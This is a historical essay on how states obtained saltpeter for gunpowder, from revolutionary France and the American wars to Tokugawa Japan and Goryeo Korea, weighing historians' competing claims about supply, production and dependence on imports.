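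France had far too few people who knew the work. On 1 February 1794, the National Convention set up a three-member commission for arms and powder. An order the next day, described in *L'École de Mars*, summoned two gunners from every district to Paris. They had to be sturdy, intelligent and between 25 and 30, and one of each pair had to be able to read and write. They spent thirty days learning to refine saltpeter, make powder and cast cannon. Many then worked for a while in the Paris refinery, powder works and foundries before going home to teach others.

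In his *Rapport du représentant Barère, au nom du comité de salut public* of 14 July 1794, Bertrand Barère, another member of the Committee, counted more than 6,000 workshops. The neighborhoods of Paris had supplied nearly 600,000 pounds, or 294 tons, since the winter. Their new workshops were producing about 50,000 pounds every ten days, and the city's regular makers another 40,000. At that rate, Paris alone would have made about 1,600 tons in a year, more than all of France in 1784. The Committee had also set each district a target of at least 1,000 pounds every ten days, which would bring in at least 20 million pounds a year. Barère gave no national total for what people had actually collected.

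Refining saltpeter used to take two months and now took a few days. Barère said that the new Paris refinery handled 30,000 pounds a day, and that the new powder works at Grenelle, on the edge of the city, made 25,000 pounds of powder a day. Later in the same speech he put the refinery at 14,000 and Grenelle at 12,000 to 15,000. Even the lowest figure for Grenelle was more than the 8,000 pounds he gave for all the old monarchy's powder works.

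He was frank about the difficulties but blamed many of them on selfishness and treachery. Some places had no boilers, and others had no trained workers. Several districts were short of potash, which France had always bought abroad. Prieur had proposed getting some by burning the forests where royalist rebels were hiding. The Committee also wanted factories to make soda from sea salt, so that glassmakers and laundries could use soda and leave the potash for saltpeter. The regular makers resented the newcomers and worked slowly to make the job last, and the old powder service competed with the new revolutionary one for saltpeter.

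Le Roux describes how the government built the Grenelle gunpowder factory in about two months and used a new mixing process that took four hours instead of twenty-one. By the end of June 1794, the factory had more than 1,500 workers in a space designed for about 700 and was making over 30 percent of France's powder. It blew up on 31 August. The compensation lists recorded 536 dead and 827 injured, but the real numbers were higher.

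### Did French production collapse?

Frey says that emergency collection kept production going for only the first three years of the war, and that the French saltpeter industry then collapsed. David Cressy, according to a summary of his book in Reviews in History, takes nearly the opposite view, that the system Lavoisier had built up went on to meet the needs of revolutionary France.

Frey's evidence for a collapse is thin. He cites two books, one on the soldiers of the Revolution and one on its local committees, and gives no output figures for the years in question. He says the industry had also collapsed in the Seven Years' War, although by his own account it produced 761 tons then. He partly blames Lavoisier's arrest, but Lavoisier had already left the Régie. Bret, who has studied the powder service much more closely, concludes that it came through the Revolution without real upheaval,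 thanks to the reforms made since 1775.

Saltpeter output must nonetheless have fallen far below its 1794 peak, because the campaign was using up nitrates that had built up under French houses over many years. Barère said that most Paris neighborhoods were not yet halfway through their work. If they had as much left to collect as they had already delivered, the new workshops would have finished it in about four months. He assured the Convention that the earth would quickly regain its nitrates once people put it back, but English saltpetermen had usually had to wait four years. For the longer term he promised nitre beds, which had already disappointed the Régie.

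Politics probably reduced output as well. Le Roux finds that war production in Paris gradually disappeared under the more moderate government that took over after Robespierre's fall in July 1794. By then the danger of invasion had passed and French armies were in Belgium. Saltpeter collection continued for a time, however. The Convention's record for one sitting in October 1794, *Séance du 13 vendémiaire an III*, includes a report that the district of Dreux had produced 4,526 pounds in ten days in September, more than four times its minimum. A new law in 1797, *Loi relative à l'exploitation, à la fabrication et à la vente*, regulated the working, manufacture and sale of powder and saltpeter, so the industry evidently still existed.

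Cressy therefore seems to be right about the emergency, and Frey partly right about what followed. France found enough saltpeter at home to get through the most dangerous year of the war, then returned to a much lower rate of production that the permanent service could sustain. Nobody has given reliable totals for the later 1790s, so it is hard to say how far production fell.

How much France had depended on India for saltpeter before the war is also less clear than Prieur and Barère claimed. Prieur, who wanted to persuade people that the saltpeter was under their feet, told the Convention that France had always imported very little. Seven months later Barère, who wanted to make the achievement look as large as possible, told it that nearly all of France's saltpeter had come from India. Prieur was closer to the truth, at least for the 1780s. The old monarchy's works needed about 1,070 tons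 of saltpeter a year if they made 8,000 pounds of powder a day, and France was collecting more than that by 1784, though it lost some in refining.

At 24 sous a pound, the Committee's 20 million pounds of emergency saltpeter would have cost 24 million livres a year, forty times what France spent on saltpeter in the Seven Years' War. The price per pound had roughly tripled since then, though much of the increase was because the revolutionary paper money had lost value.

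### Napoleon's tactics and Sicilian sulfur

Frey also believes a lack of powder shaped the way Napoleon fought. In his account, Napoleon gave most of the powder to the artillery, which battered the enemy with massed guns. The infantry then advanced in deep columns and relied on the bayonet, because it had too few cartridges for a long exchange of fire. French production of musket powder peaked at about 680 tons a year, enough for six million cartridges a month. Frey says this gave each French soldier about thirty rounds, while a British soldier often carried three times as many.

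Some evidence suggests that ammunition was short. In June 1800, Napoleon wrote from Italy that field guns were nothing without a thousand rounds each, and he repeatedly begged the authorities for more ammunition. But he had just brought an army over the Alps, so any shortage may have come from the difficulty of moving ammunition to the front rather than from low production in France. Frey quotes no order or letter in which Napoleon gives a powder shortage as his reason for using columns.

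The timing also weakens the argument because, as Frey notes, French military thinkers had worked out the column before the war, when France had two years' powder in store. Massed artillery was also an odd choice for an army trying to save powder, since one shot from a heavy field gun used as much as well over a hundred musket shots. Scarcity may well have limited target practice. Unlike British troops, French troops did not train regularly with live rounds, which would have made their musketry worse and the bayonet more attractive. This effect is plausible but much smaller than the one Frey proposes.

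His point about sulfur is weaker. He says Europe's large supplies came from the volcanoes of southern Italy and from Tenerife, and that the Royal Navy blockaded or secured them all. This probably made sulfur more expensive in France, but he gives no example of a French mill that ran out. A year's supply for 1,500 tons of powder was only 150 to 225 tons, which smugglers could have brought in a few ships, and manufacturers could also get sulfur by heating pyrites, a common mineral. Naples, which ruled Sicily, was already France's enemy when Barère reviewed the obstacles to making powder in 1794 and did not mention sulfur.

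In 1785 the Régie also tested powder made without sulfur, following earlier French work which found that such powder kept better. One of its directors found that sulfur made the powder go off faster, and the mills kept using sulfur. In a serious sulfur shortage, they could still have made powder, though of lower quality.

### Sweden, Finland and the German states

Other European states had tried to make their own saltpeter, and for some, political resistance was a bigger obstacle than the chemistry. In the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, the Swedish crown built a network of saltpeter works in Finland, then under Swedish rule, and made peasants deliver the raw materials. Lappalainen (2021), in *Manufacturing Saltpetre in Finland in the Late 16th and Early 17th Centuries*, finds that this "saltpetre tax" was a heavy burden and turned the peasants against the crown's men. The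 crown gave up the system fairly quickly. Finland's natural conditions did allow production, since two centuries later it was exporting hundreds of tons of saltpeter made in nitre beds.

Sweden kept making its own saltpeter, and by 1783 its well-regulated system produced 255 tons a year, enough for about 340 tons of powder, but at enormous cost. Peasants and landlords regarded the royal collectors as licensed thieves, because the dung and earth they took were fertilizer. Making saltpeter therefore reduced the harvest as well as using up firewood, a loss not reflected in the price. Spain's saltpeter was also so expensive to make that the government had to keep out imports with prohibitive barriers.

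France replaced imported saltpeter more successfully than most countries. The Régie paid money into the royal treasury, partly because it also had a monopoly on selling hunting powder and could recover its costs from the buyers. Frey says the reform of 1775 abolished forced collection, though Prieur told the Convention in 1793 that the law still allowed licensed makers to dig in the larger deposits. The state seems to have reduced the burden on householders without removing it, then reimposed it on everyone in the emergency.

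Most of the German states decided that making their own saltpeter was not worth the effort. A German scholar of the late eighteenth century recorded their failed attempts since the Middle Ages and noted that Indian saltpeter was better, cheaper and far more plentiful. Buying it was sensible in peacetime, and the states had several sellers. Danish merchants, for instance, bought about 350 tons a year at Patna and sold most of it in Germany.

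Relying on imported powder left German armies exposed in wartime to France, even though France sold them none. While fighting the French, they imported Dutch and Danish powder up the Rhine, and the French closed the river when they overran Holland in 1795.

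## The United States: powder shortages in 1775 and 1861

American buyers relied on imported powder even more heavily than the German states did. In 1775 thirteen colonies went to war with Britain, which had supplied nearly all their powder and cut off shipments in the hope of disarming the rebellion. By 1861 the United States had dozens of powder mills, but they depended on saltpeter from British India. Britain stopped selling it for about two months because it thought it might soon be at war with the United States.

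### Plenty of guns and one powder mill

Colonists had been trying to make powder since the 1630s, but they always had difficulty getting saltpeter. In June 1639 Massachusetts granted Edward Rawson 500 acres to make powder "if the saltpeter comes", and the venture failed. In 1642 it ordered every settlement to build a house for making saltpeter. In 1675 investors built a mill at Milton, near Boston, and the governor wrote that they would at first have to bring in saltpeter from elsewhere. Today in Science History's *Colonial Powder Mills*, an extract from a 1927 history of the industry, suggests that the investors left one of their land deeds unregistered because London disliked colonial manufactures that might make the colonies independent.

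London's trade laws discouraged colonial industry, and from the 1750s British powder was also cheaper than anything the colonists could make. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) explains that the colonists let their powder mills decay. By 1775 only one was working, at Frankford in Pennsylvania. It made very little powder, and none good enough for artillery. The colonists still had plenty of guns, since a farmer could keep using a musket his father had bought.

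On 19 October 1774 the British government banned unlicensed exports of powder, arms and ammunition from Britain. British troops also tried to seize what was already in the colonies, and an expedition to Concord, Massachusetts, on 19 April 1775 started the war. Some powder still left Britain for the colonies. The *Phillipa* sailed from London on 2 May with 13,000 pounds, partly for sale to Native Americans and partly for the king's soldiers and supporters in Georgia and Florida. Rebels intercepted the cargo, and according to *Enough Gunpowder to Start a Revolution* it became important in the first campaigns of the war.

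### Washington's 90 barrels

When George Washington took command of the rebel army outside Boston in July 1775, he asked how much powder it had and was told 303½ barrels. On 1 August he learned that this was all the powder Massachusetts had ever collected, and that the army had already used most of it. Only 36 barrels remained in store, and the whole army had about 90, as Bell (2014) recounts in *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Gen. Washington's Gunpowder Supply*. A barrel held 100 to 110 pounds, so Washington had less powder than the *Phillipa* had carried. General John Sullivan wrote that Washington did not say a word for half an hour after hearing the news.

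Dick puts the powder supply at half a pound per man. Harrington, in *Ammunition Crisis at the Siege of Boston in 1775*, counts about nine cartridges for each of just under 14,000 men, while British regulars had 60 each. Half a pound would have made many more than nine cartridges, so Harrington's figure probably leaves out part of the stock.

Washington forbade his men to take long shots at the British, giving them reasons other than the real one, a shortage of powder. He asked the neighboring colonies for more and kept the shortage secret from most of the Massachusetts legislature. New supplies came within days, and by 20 August he was writing of "daily arrivals", as quoted in Boston 1775's *Daily Arrivals of Gunpowder for Gen. Washington* (2007). On the night of 14 August, raiders working for Congress, the rebels' joint assembly, took about 100 barrels from a British magazine on Bermuda.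 A ship that Washington had asked for arrived weeks later, when the powder was already gone.

Several modern biographies credit Washington with fooling the British by spreading a rumor that he had 1,800 barrels of powder. Bell traced this story to a 1968 biography whose author had misread an earlier one. A Massachusetts man had written down the rumor on 2 July, a month before Washington knew he was short of powder.

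### Nine ways to make saltpeter

Congress and the colonies urged people to make saltpeter at home, and newspapers and pamphlets printed instructions. The historian David Hsiung collected eight sets of these instructions from 1775 and 1776, plus a magazine article from 1774. Bell (2013) reports in *How Not to Make Saltpetre* that no two of the nine agreed. The magazine recommended old mortar moistened with urine. A report endorsed by Congress warned against earth from stables, where English and French saltpeter makers looked first.

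Some of the methods left out heating the water. People who followed them got less saltpeter and a higher proportion of common salt, and could not separate the two in the usual way, by cooling a hot solution. Experienced makers could have corrected such mistakes but were reluctant to share their secrets. Confident amateurs such as the Philadelphia doctor Benjamin Rush, whether right or wrong, drowned out other people.

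Even a competent saltpeter maker starting from fresh earth needed half a year or more. Robert Treat Paine, a Massachusetts delegate to Congress, nevertheless thought the saltpeter campaign had gone well and blamed the powder-makers. In a letter of September 1776, *To Samuel Phillips, Jr*, he complained of "miserable trash" sold as gunpowder and feared that careless mills would spoil all the saltpeter. Washington also criticized powder from the new Massachusetts mills.

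But Americans had little saltpeter to spoil. By the end of 1777, they had made about 115,000 pounds of powder from their own saltpeter. If the powder was three quarters saltpeter, they had produced only about 39 tons in two and a half years. In 1794, the neighborhoods of Paris delivered 294 tons in about half a year. Paris had older cellars to dig in, and the French government had an experienced powder service to train new workers, while most Americans had only a newspaper article to follow.

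### The Secret Committee and the smugglers

Congress had already turned to merchants. They needed goods to sell abroad to pay for powder, but the colonies had agreed in 1774 to restrict their trade in protest against Britain. In July 1775 Congress let any ship that brought in munitions carry out produce, mostly tobacco. Two weeks later it set aside $50,000 for merchants to buy powder at a 5 percent commission, according to HistoryNet. On 19 September it set up a Secret Committee to contract for up to 500 tons of powder, about a hundred times what Washington's army had held at the beginning of August. Part of this could come as saltpeter and sulfur.

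Much of the powder came through the West Indies, where American ships could buy it at French Martinique and Guadeloupe or at the tiny Dutch island of St. Eustatius. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* reports that fourteen ships brought 100,000 hundredweight from Martinique in nine days in May 1776, and that twelve more brought 10,000 hundredweight each in July. The May cargoes alone would come to 10 million pounds, over four times as much powder as the Americans had in the war's first two and a half years. The figures would make sense if they were in pounds, with each of the May ships carrying about 7,000. American Rifleman's *Washington's Gunpowder Shortage* (2026) mentions a March 1777 report in a Virginia newspaper of a single cargo of 30,000 pounds from St. Eustatius.

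Sellers took advantage of the shortage. In late 1775 John Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, offered the army a ton of powder at six shillings a pound, 50% more than Washington had paid another supplier in October. Boston 1775's *John Brown's Gunpowder for Sale* (2018) describes how Brown played two possible buyers off against each other for a couple of weeks to get his price.

In March 1776 Congress sent Silas Deane, a Connecticut merchant and politician, to France, where he worked with Beaumarchais, a confidant of Louis XVI who set up a front company to ship arms and powder to the rebels. Dick credits Deane with arranging almost a million pounds of powder. Smithsonian magazine's *How an American Merchant, a French Official and a Pioneering Chemist Smuggled* gives Lavoisier, the chemist who was then helping to reform French powder production, much of the credit for the supply.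 But his reforms can hardly have mattered so early, since French saltpeter output had barely risen by 1776.

### Where the powder came from

Stephenson's *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776* (1925) adds up the powder available to the Americans from the start of the war to the end of 1777.

| Origin of the powder | Pounds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| In the colonies when the war began | 80,000 | 3% |
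| Made there from home-made saltpeter | 115,000 | 5% |
| Made there from imported saltpeter | 698,000 | 30% |
| Imported ready-made | 1,454,000 | 62% |

More than nine tenths of the total therefore came from abroad, either as powder or as saltpeter. Gilbert (1957), in *Gunpowder Production in Post-Revolutionary Maryland*, takes the same proportion from Stephenson. The Smithsonian's figure of roughly two million pounds smuggled by France exceeds all the ready-made powder in Stephenson's count. It may include powder that American mills made from imported saltpeter. Adding that powder would bring Stephenson's count to about 2.15 million pounds, though not all of it was French.

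The Americans learned to mill powder much faster than they learned to make saltpeter, and their mills could run as long as merchants imported saltpeter. Most of the mills were small. Goodrich finds that one in Virginia made at most fifty pounds a day. At that rate, it would have needed about six months to make as much powder as Washington had when he thought the army was in desperate danger. In early 1776, Congress planned for the Continental Powder Works in Pennsylvania to make eight tons a month. According to American Rifleman, British troops burned it down in September 1777. But in a comment on Dick's article, Scott Houting, a park ranger at Valley Forge, says that suspected arson had already destroyed the works in March and that the British only finished off the ruins.

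All the mills were vulnerable to a break in the saltpeter supply, and many ran out in 1777. Production fell abruptly just as French powder was arriving in large quantities.

Britain's ban made powder scarce and expensive but did not end the rebellion. Britain controlled its own mills and, since 1757, most of India's saltpeter exports, but France and the Dutch Republic had their own powder. The French government supplied the Americans to weaken Britain, and Dutch merchants did so for profit. By the end of 1777 the Americans had received about 1,065 tons of powder, or around 425 a year, when Britain was using more than 1,600 a year. They could fight on that amount only by rationing it. According to Dick, Washington repeated his orders against waste throughout the war, and in 1780 his artillery commander, Henry Knox, estimated that a siege of New York would take more powder than the army could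 expect to have.

### Du Pont's trip to London

After independence Americans built many more powder mills. Eleuthère Irénée du Pont, who had trained in Lavoisier's powder service, began building his works near Wilmington, Delaware, in 1802. Fagal (2017), in *The Mills of Liberty*, attributes the company's rise to foreign capital and good connections in the federal government, which rival mills lacked. By 1860 the company was making nearly 40 percent of the country's powder, according to The Civil War Monitor's *Coal for the Furnaces is as important as Gunpowder for the Guns*. When the Civil War began in 1861, the North had more than fifty mills, though many were small and made only crude blasting powder for mines.

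These mills had replaced British powder, but the best-known source of their saltpeter was British India, which the British government had ruled directly since 1858. In the autumn of 1861, the federal government sent Lammot du Pont, the founder's grandson, to England to buy a year's supply, about three million pounds or 1,360 tons. Thuersam (2018), in *Lincoln’s Diplomatic Dilemma*, reprints part of an account of the trip by the historians Harold Hancock and Norman Wilkinson. (Thuersam's own sympathies are with the South, but the passage is theirs.)

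On 8 November, du Pont's third day at sea, an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and took off two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell. The news reached Britain on 25 November. Two days later, J. MacKenzie warned the Foreign Secretary, Lord Russell, about the size of du Pont's purchases. MacKenzie thought the Americans were stocking up because they had already decided to break with Britain.

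He was probably wrong about the motive, since the Union had a large war to fight at home. He was also wrong to think that du Pont had bought more than a year's supply even for wartime. Wilson (2003), in *Gentlemanly Price-Fixing and Its Limits*, finds that the Union army bought about 13,000 tons of powder during the war and that the navy used about half as much. Making that much powder over four years would have taken an average of more than seven million pounds of saltpeter a year, so du Pont's three million would have lasted about five months. Neither man could have known in 1861 how much powder the war would use.

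On 30 November the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, asked his cabinet to consider banning exports of arms, powder and saltpeter. He argued that Britain would look ridiculous if its soldiers died from "gunpowder supplied by us". The government imposed the ban by royal proclamation and extended it to lead and other nitrates. Du Pont had money and a willing seller but could not ship the saltpeter, so he prepared to go home for instructions.

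### Did the saltpeter ban settle the Trent affair?

Lincoln's cabinet agreed on 26 December to give up the envoys. Hewett reported in *Messrs Mason and Slidell on board Rinaldo* that the two men boarded his British warship off Massachusetts on 1 January 1862. Britain lifted its export bans on 5 February, about two months after imposing them, according to Osborne's *Britain rescinds its Trent Affair restrictions on the export of saltpeter*.

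The threat of war explains the settlement better than a trade of saltpeter for the envoys, though the order of events might suggest such a trade. Britain was preparing troops for Canada, its arsenals were working night and day, and it had told its minister in Washington to close the embassy if the Americans refused its demands. Du Pont expected France to fight on Britain's side. A war would have cut off nearly everything the Union bought overseas, including Indian saltpeter, so the ban added little to what Lincoln already stood to lose.

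It did make a war harder to prepare for, because the Union could not build up a reserve while it was deciding whether to give in. Hagley's *The American Civil War*, from the museum on the site of the du Pont works, calls du Pont's talks in London critical to the Union war effort. That seems fair for the war as a whole, but it does not mean that saltpeter decided the diplomacy.

Palmerston wanted to avoid arming a country that Britain might soon be fighting, and his memorandum does not read like a plan to bargain with saltpeter. He also thought that withholding supplies might end the Civil War sooner, which would bring back Southern cotton. This second reason would have justified keeping the ban even after the envoys' release, so Britain's decision to drop it suggests that he cared more about the first.

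A ban of a year or two would have been much more dangerous. In 1775 Britain's rivals could sell the rebels powder they made themselves, but the Union would have had trouble finding another seller of millions of pounds of saltpeter. The danger was in supply rather than cost, since Wilson puts the bill for all the Union's powder at about $10 million, less than 1 percent of what it spent on military supplies.

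### The Confederacy makes its own

The Southern states could not count on buying saltpeter because the Union navy was blockading their ports. Cleveland Civil War Roundtable's *The Chief Chemist of the Confederacy* quotes the Confederate ordnance chief, Josiah Gorgas, as saying that the South had no saltpeter in store in April 1861. Ted Savas, writing for HistoryNet, estimates that the Confederacy had barely enough powder for a month of active fighting. Its four private mills could hardly supply their own neighborhoods.

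The Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, gave the problem to George Washington Rains, an officer who had taught chemistry at West Point and later run an ironworks. Rains had never made gunpowder and worked from an English booklet that described the process but not the machines. He chose Augusta, Georgia, for the new mill because it was far from the fighting and had a canal and good railways. Construction of the Augusta Powder Works, which cost $385,000, began in September 1861, and the mill made its first powder on 10 April 1862.

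Rains had more trouble with the mill's raw material, saltpeter, than with the mill itself. The South had limestone caves with floors rich in nitrates, partly from bat droppings, and Americans had mined some of them for saltpeter in the War of 1812. Rains visited scores of caves, reorganized the mining contracts and wrote a pamphlet on how to work them. Firearms History (2016) mentions that Robert Cravens, a cave owner in Tennessee, contracted in 1861 to supply 20,000 pounds. By October a refinery at Nashville was producing 1,500 pounds a day. But many of the caves were near the front, and the Confederates lost them one after another as the Union armies advanced.

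In April 1862 the Confederate government authorized its officers to seize saltpeter from anyone who refused to sell or wanted more than 50 cents a pound. It also told them to give saltpeter priority over all other government stores on the railways. The caves still could not meet demand, so the government turned to nitre beds. Joseph LeConte, a professor in South Carolina, wrote a pamphlet for planters that combined French, Prussian, Swedish and Swiss methods. Firearms History's *The History of Saltpeter* (2016) reproduces much of it. LeConte warned that a planter starting from scratch would wait eighteen months to two years for a dependable supply. He urged planters not to be discouraged, since the war would probably last that long and the beds would make excellent manure if it did not.

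He was right about the length of the war, but the beds seem to have added little to the supply before it ended. Blockade runners, fast ships that slipped past the Union navy, also brought in saltpeter.

The refinery at Augusta could handle between 8,000 and 10,000 pounds of saltpeter a day. At the higher rate it could have refined du Pont's order of three million pounds in ten months. Rains later put the mill's total output at 2.75 million pounds of powder in three years. That much powder needed only about two million pounds of saltpeter, so the refinery must have stood idle or nearly idle much of the time. The Union army bought more than nine times as much powder, but the Confederacy had started the war with practically none.

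The army kept taking skilled white workers from the works, and Rains replaced many of them with black workers, most or all of them enslaved. By the end of 1863, black workers were doing 48 percent of the skilled jobs. From January 1864 they also ran the saltpeter refinery without direct white supervision. Savas notes that they were making powder for an army fighting to keep them enslaved.

The Confederacy, which had once depended on Northern powder, now depended on a single mill in Augusta. Savas thinks the city's capture would have ended the Southern war effort almost immediately. The Union general William T. Sherman passed through Georgia in 1864 without attacking Augusta, and the mill was still working when the war ended in April 1865. The blockade made powder costly and forced the Confederacy to use scarce labor to get saltpeter from caves and dung heaps, but it did not leave the Confederate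 armies without powder.

### The end of dependence on Indian saltpeter

Du Pont had patented part of the solution four years before his trip to London. *A Manufacturer in Wartime* (Hancock and Wilkinson 1966) dates his "Improvement in Gunpowder" to 19 May 1857. The powder used sodium nitrate, which lay in enormous beds in the Atacama Desert on the west coast of South America. Merchants had exported the nitrate since about 1830. The richest fields belonged to Peru and Bolivia until Chile took them in a war that began in 1879.

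Du Pont's "soda powder" was cheap and worked well in mines and quarries, but its sodium nitrate absorbed moisture from the air, so it was poorly suited to an army that had to store powder for years. For this reason, the inventor of soda powder still had to go to London for Indian saltpeter in 1861. Manufacturers could also turn sodium nitrate into ordinary saltpeter by reacting it with potassium salts. This became much cheaper after Germany began mining those salts on a large scale in the 1860s, and users could then get military-grade saltpeter without buying from India.

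Smokeless propellants ended the use of saltpeter in guns. The French chemist Paul Vieille made the first successful one for rifles in 1884, and the French army adopted it in 1886. Alfred Nobel patented another in 1887, and Britain followed with cordite in 1889. The main ingredient in these propellants was cotton or another form of cellulose treated with nitric acid. They gave more power than black powder and left almost no smoke, so the major armies switched within a few years.

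Nitric acid still had to be made from a nitrate, in practice sodium nitrate from Chile. When the First World War began in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from this supply, much as British ships had once cut France off from Bengal's saltpeter. But in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber had shown how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and the chemical company BASF had opened a factory to do it at Oppau in 1913. During the war, German firms expanded production and converted the ammonia into nitric acid, which let Germany fight on until 1918 without Chilean nitrate.

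## Japan and Korea: guns copied quickly, saltpeter hard to get

In the sixteenth century, Japanese smiths were soon making muskets in great numbers, but nearly all of Japan's saltpeter came by sea from China and Southeast Asia. Germany was in a similar position in 1914, when it could build any gun it wanted but had to find the nitrate to fire them. Germany, however, had a chemical industry that could supply the nitrate, which Japan had lacked.

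The historian Sun Laichen argues in *Saltpetre Trade and Warfare in Early Modern Asia* (2015) that this sort of mismatch was normal. Saltpeter and sulfur mostly came from different places. He says that between about 1390 and 1850 no country or region had enough of both to make the powder it needed for war, so each had to trade for at least one. Japan had sulfur but almost no saltpeter, while China had plenty of saltpeter but little sulfur it could easily use.

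The argument fits East Asia well but is probably too strong as a rule for the whole world. The Ottoman Empire seems to have met its own needs for most of this period, although it had some trouble getting sulfur. A safer claim is that hardly any state could get both ingredients cheaply. Sun also criticizes historians of saltpeter, including James Frey, for viewing Asia too much from the perspective of India. The criticism seems fair, since East and Southeast Asia are the weakest part of Frey's estimate of world output.

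### How saltpeter reached Japan

Zheng Shungong, a Chinese envoy who was in Japan from 1555 to 1557, reported that the country made no saltpeter. Japan bought it illegally from nearby China and from distant Siam (now Thailand). Zheng may have exaggerated slightly, but Iwamoto and Bytheway (2011), in *Japan's Official Relations with Shamuro (Siam), 1599–1745*, agree that Japan imported almost all the saltpeter it used. It had no large natural deposits, such as the bat droppings in the caves of Southeast Asia, and few people in Japan knew how to make saltpeter artificially.

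Muskets had spread much faster. Portuguese visitors introduced them in the 1540s, and by the 1590s up to 30 percent of the men in some lords' armies carried one.

In the late sixteenth century, saltpeter reached Japanese armies by three main routes. Portuguese ships carried it to Nagasaki from Macau, their settlement on the Chinese coast. Chinese smugglers took it directly from Fujian province to Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. Other traders brought Chinese or Southeast Asian saltpeter to Luzon, in the Philippines, and sold it on to Kyushu.

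Wang Zhi was the most famous of the smugglers. Fujita, Momoki and Reid (2013), in *Offshore Asia*, class him with the Chinese "merchant-pirates" based in Kyushu. Many smugglers alternated between trade and plunder. The discovery of silver in Japan in the 1530s gave them customers who could pay well, and some gentry and officials on the Chinese coast protected them for a share of the profits.

All three routes ended in Kyushu, so the lords there had the first chance to buy. In a letter of 1567, one of them, Ōtomo Sōrin, asked the Catholic bishop at Macau to have the Portuguese sell saltpeter to him and not to his enemy, Mōri Motonari. But the Portuguese were only one group of sellers. The Mōri could probably have bought from Chinese smugglers instead, and they remained one of the most powerful families in Japan.

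At the end of the 1560s, Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who began unifying Japan, took control of Sakai, a port near Osaka that made guns and traded overseas. An inland lord could have his own smiths make muskets, but he had to buy his saltpeter from merchants who imported it through someone else's port.

Supplies became tight during the war in Korea. Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, invaded Korea in 1592, hoping to go on and conquer China. The fighting sharply reduced the munitions that reached Luzon from China, and the Spanish there ran short as well. Katō Kiyomasa, one of Hideyoshi's main generals, was very worried about running out of powder. In December 1593, he wrote home from Korea with orders for a trading voyage, probably to Luzon. He seems to have planned to sell wheat there for gold and spend it on lead and saltpeter in Japan. Saltpeter was therefore still on sale in Japan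 in the second year of the war, but it was hard to pay for. The Japanese kept fighting until Hideyoshi died in 1598.

### Ieyasu's letters to Siam

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. Hideyoshi's young heir, Toyotomi Hideyori, still held Osaka Castle, and Ieyasu expected to have to fight him. Iwamoto and Bytheway translate the letters that Ieyasu and his aide Honda Masazumi sent to Siam and to Patani, a small kingdom on the Malay Peninsula.

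| Year | Recipient | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1599 | Ruler of Patani | Friendship and more trade |
| 1602 | Ruler of Patani | Safety of visiting merchants |
| 1606 | Ruler of Patani | Complaint about attacks on Japanese merchants |
| 1606 | King of Siam | Request for incense wood and fine muskets |
| 1608 | Siam's trade minister | Request for muskets and a shipload of saltpeter |
| 1610 | King of Siam | Thanks for the muskets and saltpeter promised for the next year |

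In 1608 Honda wrote that he imagined Siam restricted saltpeter exports, and asked for special permission. According to Sun, Ieyasu told the king that he wanted guns and saltpeter "more than gold brocade".

His presents to the king in 1610 included fifty Japanese muskets, so he was not short of guns. Iwamoto and Bytheway think he wanted Siamese guns to study and compare with Japanese ones. He needed the saltpeter to fight a war.

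Fifty tons of saltpeter, a modest cargo for one ship, would have made enough powder for about ten million musket shots. Embargoes on saltpeter were hard to enforce partly because a few ships that slipped through could supply a whole campaign.

The letters show that Siam promised the saltpeter, but not that it arrived. Official correspondence seems to have stopped after 1610, though the prefect of Nagasaki reported two ships from Siam in 1613. Ieyasu besieged Osaka in the winter of 1614 and again in 1615, when the castle fell and Hideyori killed himself. By then the shogunate had issued 45 licences for voyages to Siam and nearby ports, several of them to Kyushu lords.

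Iwamoto and Bytheway call saltpeter the driving force behind much of Japan's trade with Europeans and Southeast Asia. They have a good case for Ieyasu's dealings with Siam from 1608. For the trade as a whole, the claim goes too far, because Japanese merchants also exported a great deal of silver to pay for Chinese silk. The letters to Patani do not mention saltpeter, and neither does the first letter to Siam. (Ieyasu did add in that letter that the ship's master would explain some other matters in person, and saltpeter may have been one of them.)

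### Saltpeter from under the floor

By the late 1630s, Japan was making some saltpeter. People taking down old wooden houses found it in the ground beneath the floorboards, where urine had seeped in from the adjoining toilet. It also formed in straw mats that had soaked up urine for twenty or thirty years. These discoveries showed people where to look and suggested how to make more. The nitre beds that Narihiro and colleagues sampled under farmhouse floors were based on the same idea.

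Output was small, but by this time Japan did not need much. After the fall of Osaka the shogunate had no serious rival, and the only large-scale fighting in the following decades was the Shimabara Rebellion, a peasant rising of 1637–38. The shogunate encouraged each lord to store saltpeter, and Japan bought more from Chinese and Portuguese merchants when it had to. Japan now had little reason to trade with Siam. In 1639 it ended its trade with the Portuguese, leaving the Chinese and the Dutch to supply its imports.

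Peace therefore did more than the saltpeter makers to end Japan's dependence on imported saltpeter. The import-dependent states in the earlier cases could not end their dependence this way, because they all had enemies they could not ignore. In Japan the remaining danger was a rebellion by one of the lords. Huber (2026), in *All political power comes from the barrel of a gun*, notes that the Tokugawa shoguns confined gunmaking to a single city and banned imported guns, which kept the lords from collecting enough guns to threaten the government. People could still own guns for hunting.

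Japan had made enough saltpeter for two centuries of peace, but that did not mean it could supply an army in wartime. This weakness mattered again when a foreign war looked possible. The shogunate was thinking about saltpeter during its negotiations of 1853 and 1854 with Commodore Perry, who had arrived with American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Iwamoto and Bytheway say that Japan did not solve the problems of making saltpeter until 1863, when it set up a Saltpeter Guild.

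### Choe Museon and the Chinese merchant

Korea learned to make saltpeter in the fourteenth century, long before it had muskets. It wanted powder to fight Japanese pirates, who were raiding its coasts and sometimes marching far inland. *The General of Goryeo* describes an attack by several thousand of them in July 1376, after which farmers in the worst-hit areas stopped planting. (Goryeo was the dynasty that ruled Korea until 1392.)

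Koreans knew about gunpowder before Choe Museon, who is popularly believed to have introduced it. *최무선과 화약병기*, a Korean article on Choe and gunpowder weapons, lists earlier records of fireworks and weapons, including a test in 1356 in which officials watched a gun shoot an arrow. But Korea relied on China for supplies. In 1373 King Gongmin asked the new Ming dynasty for guns and powder to use on ships against the pirates, and according to the article, the Ming supplied saltpeter the following May.

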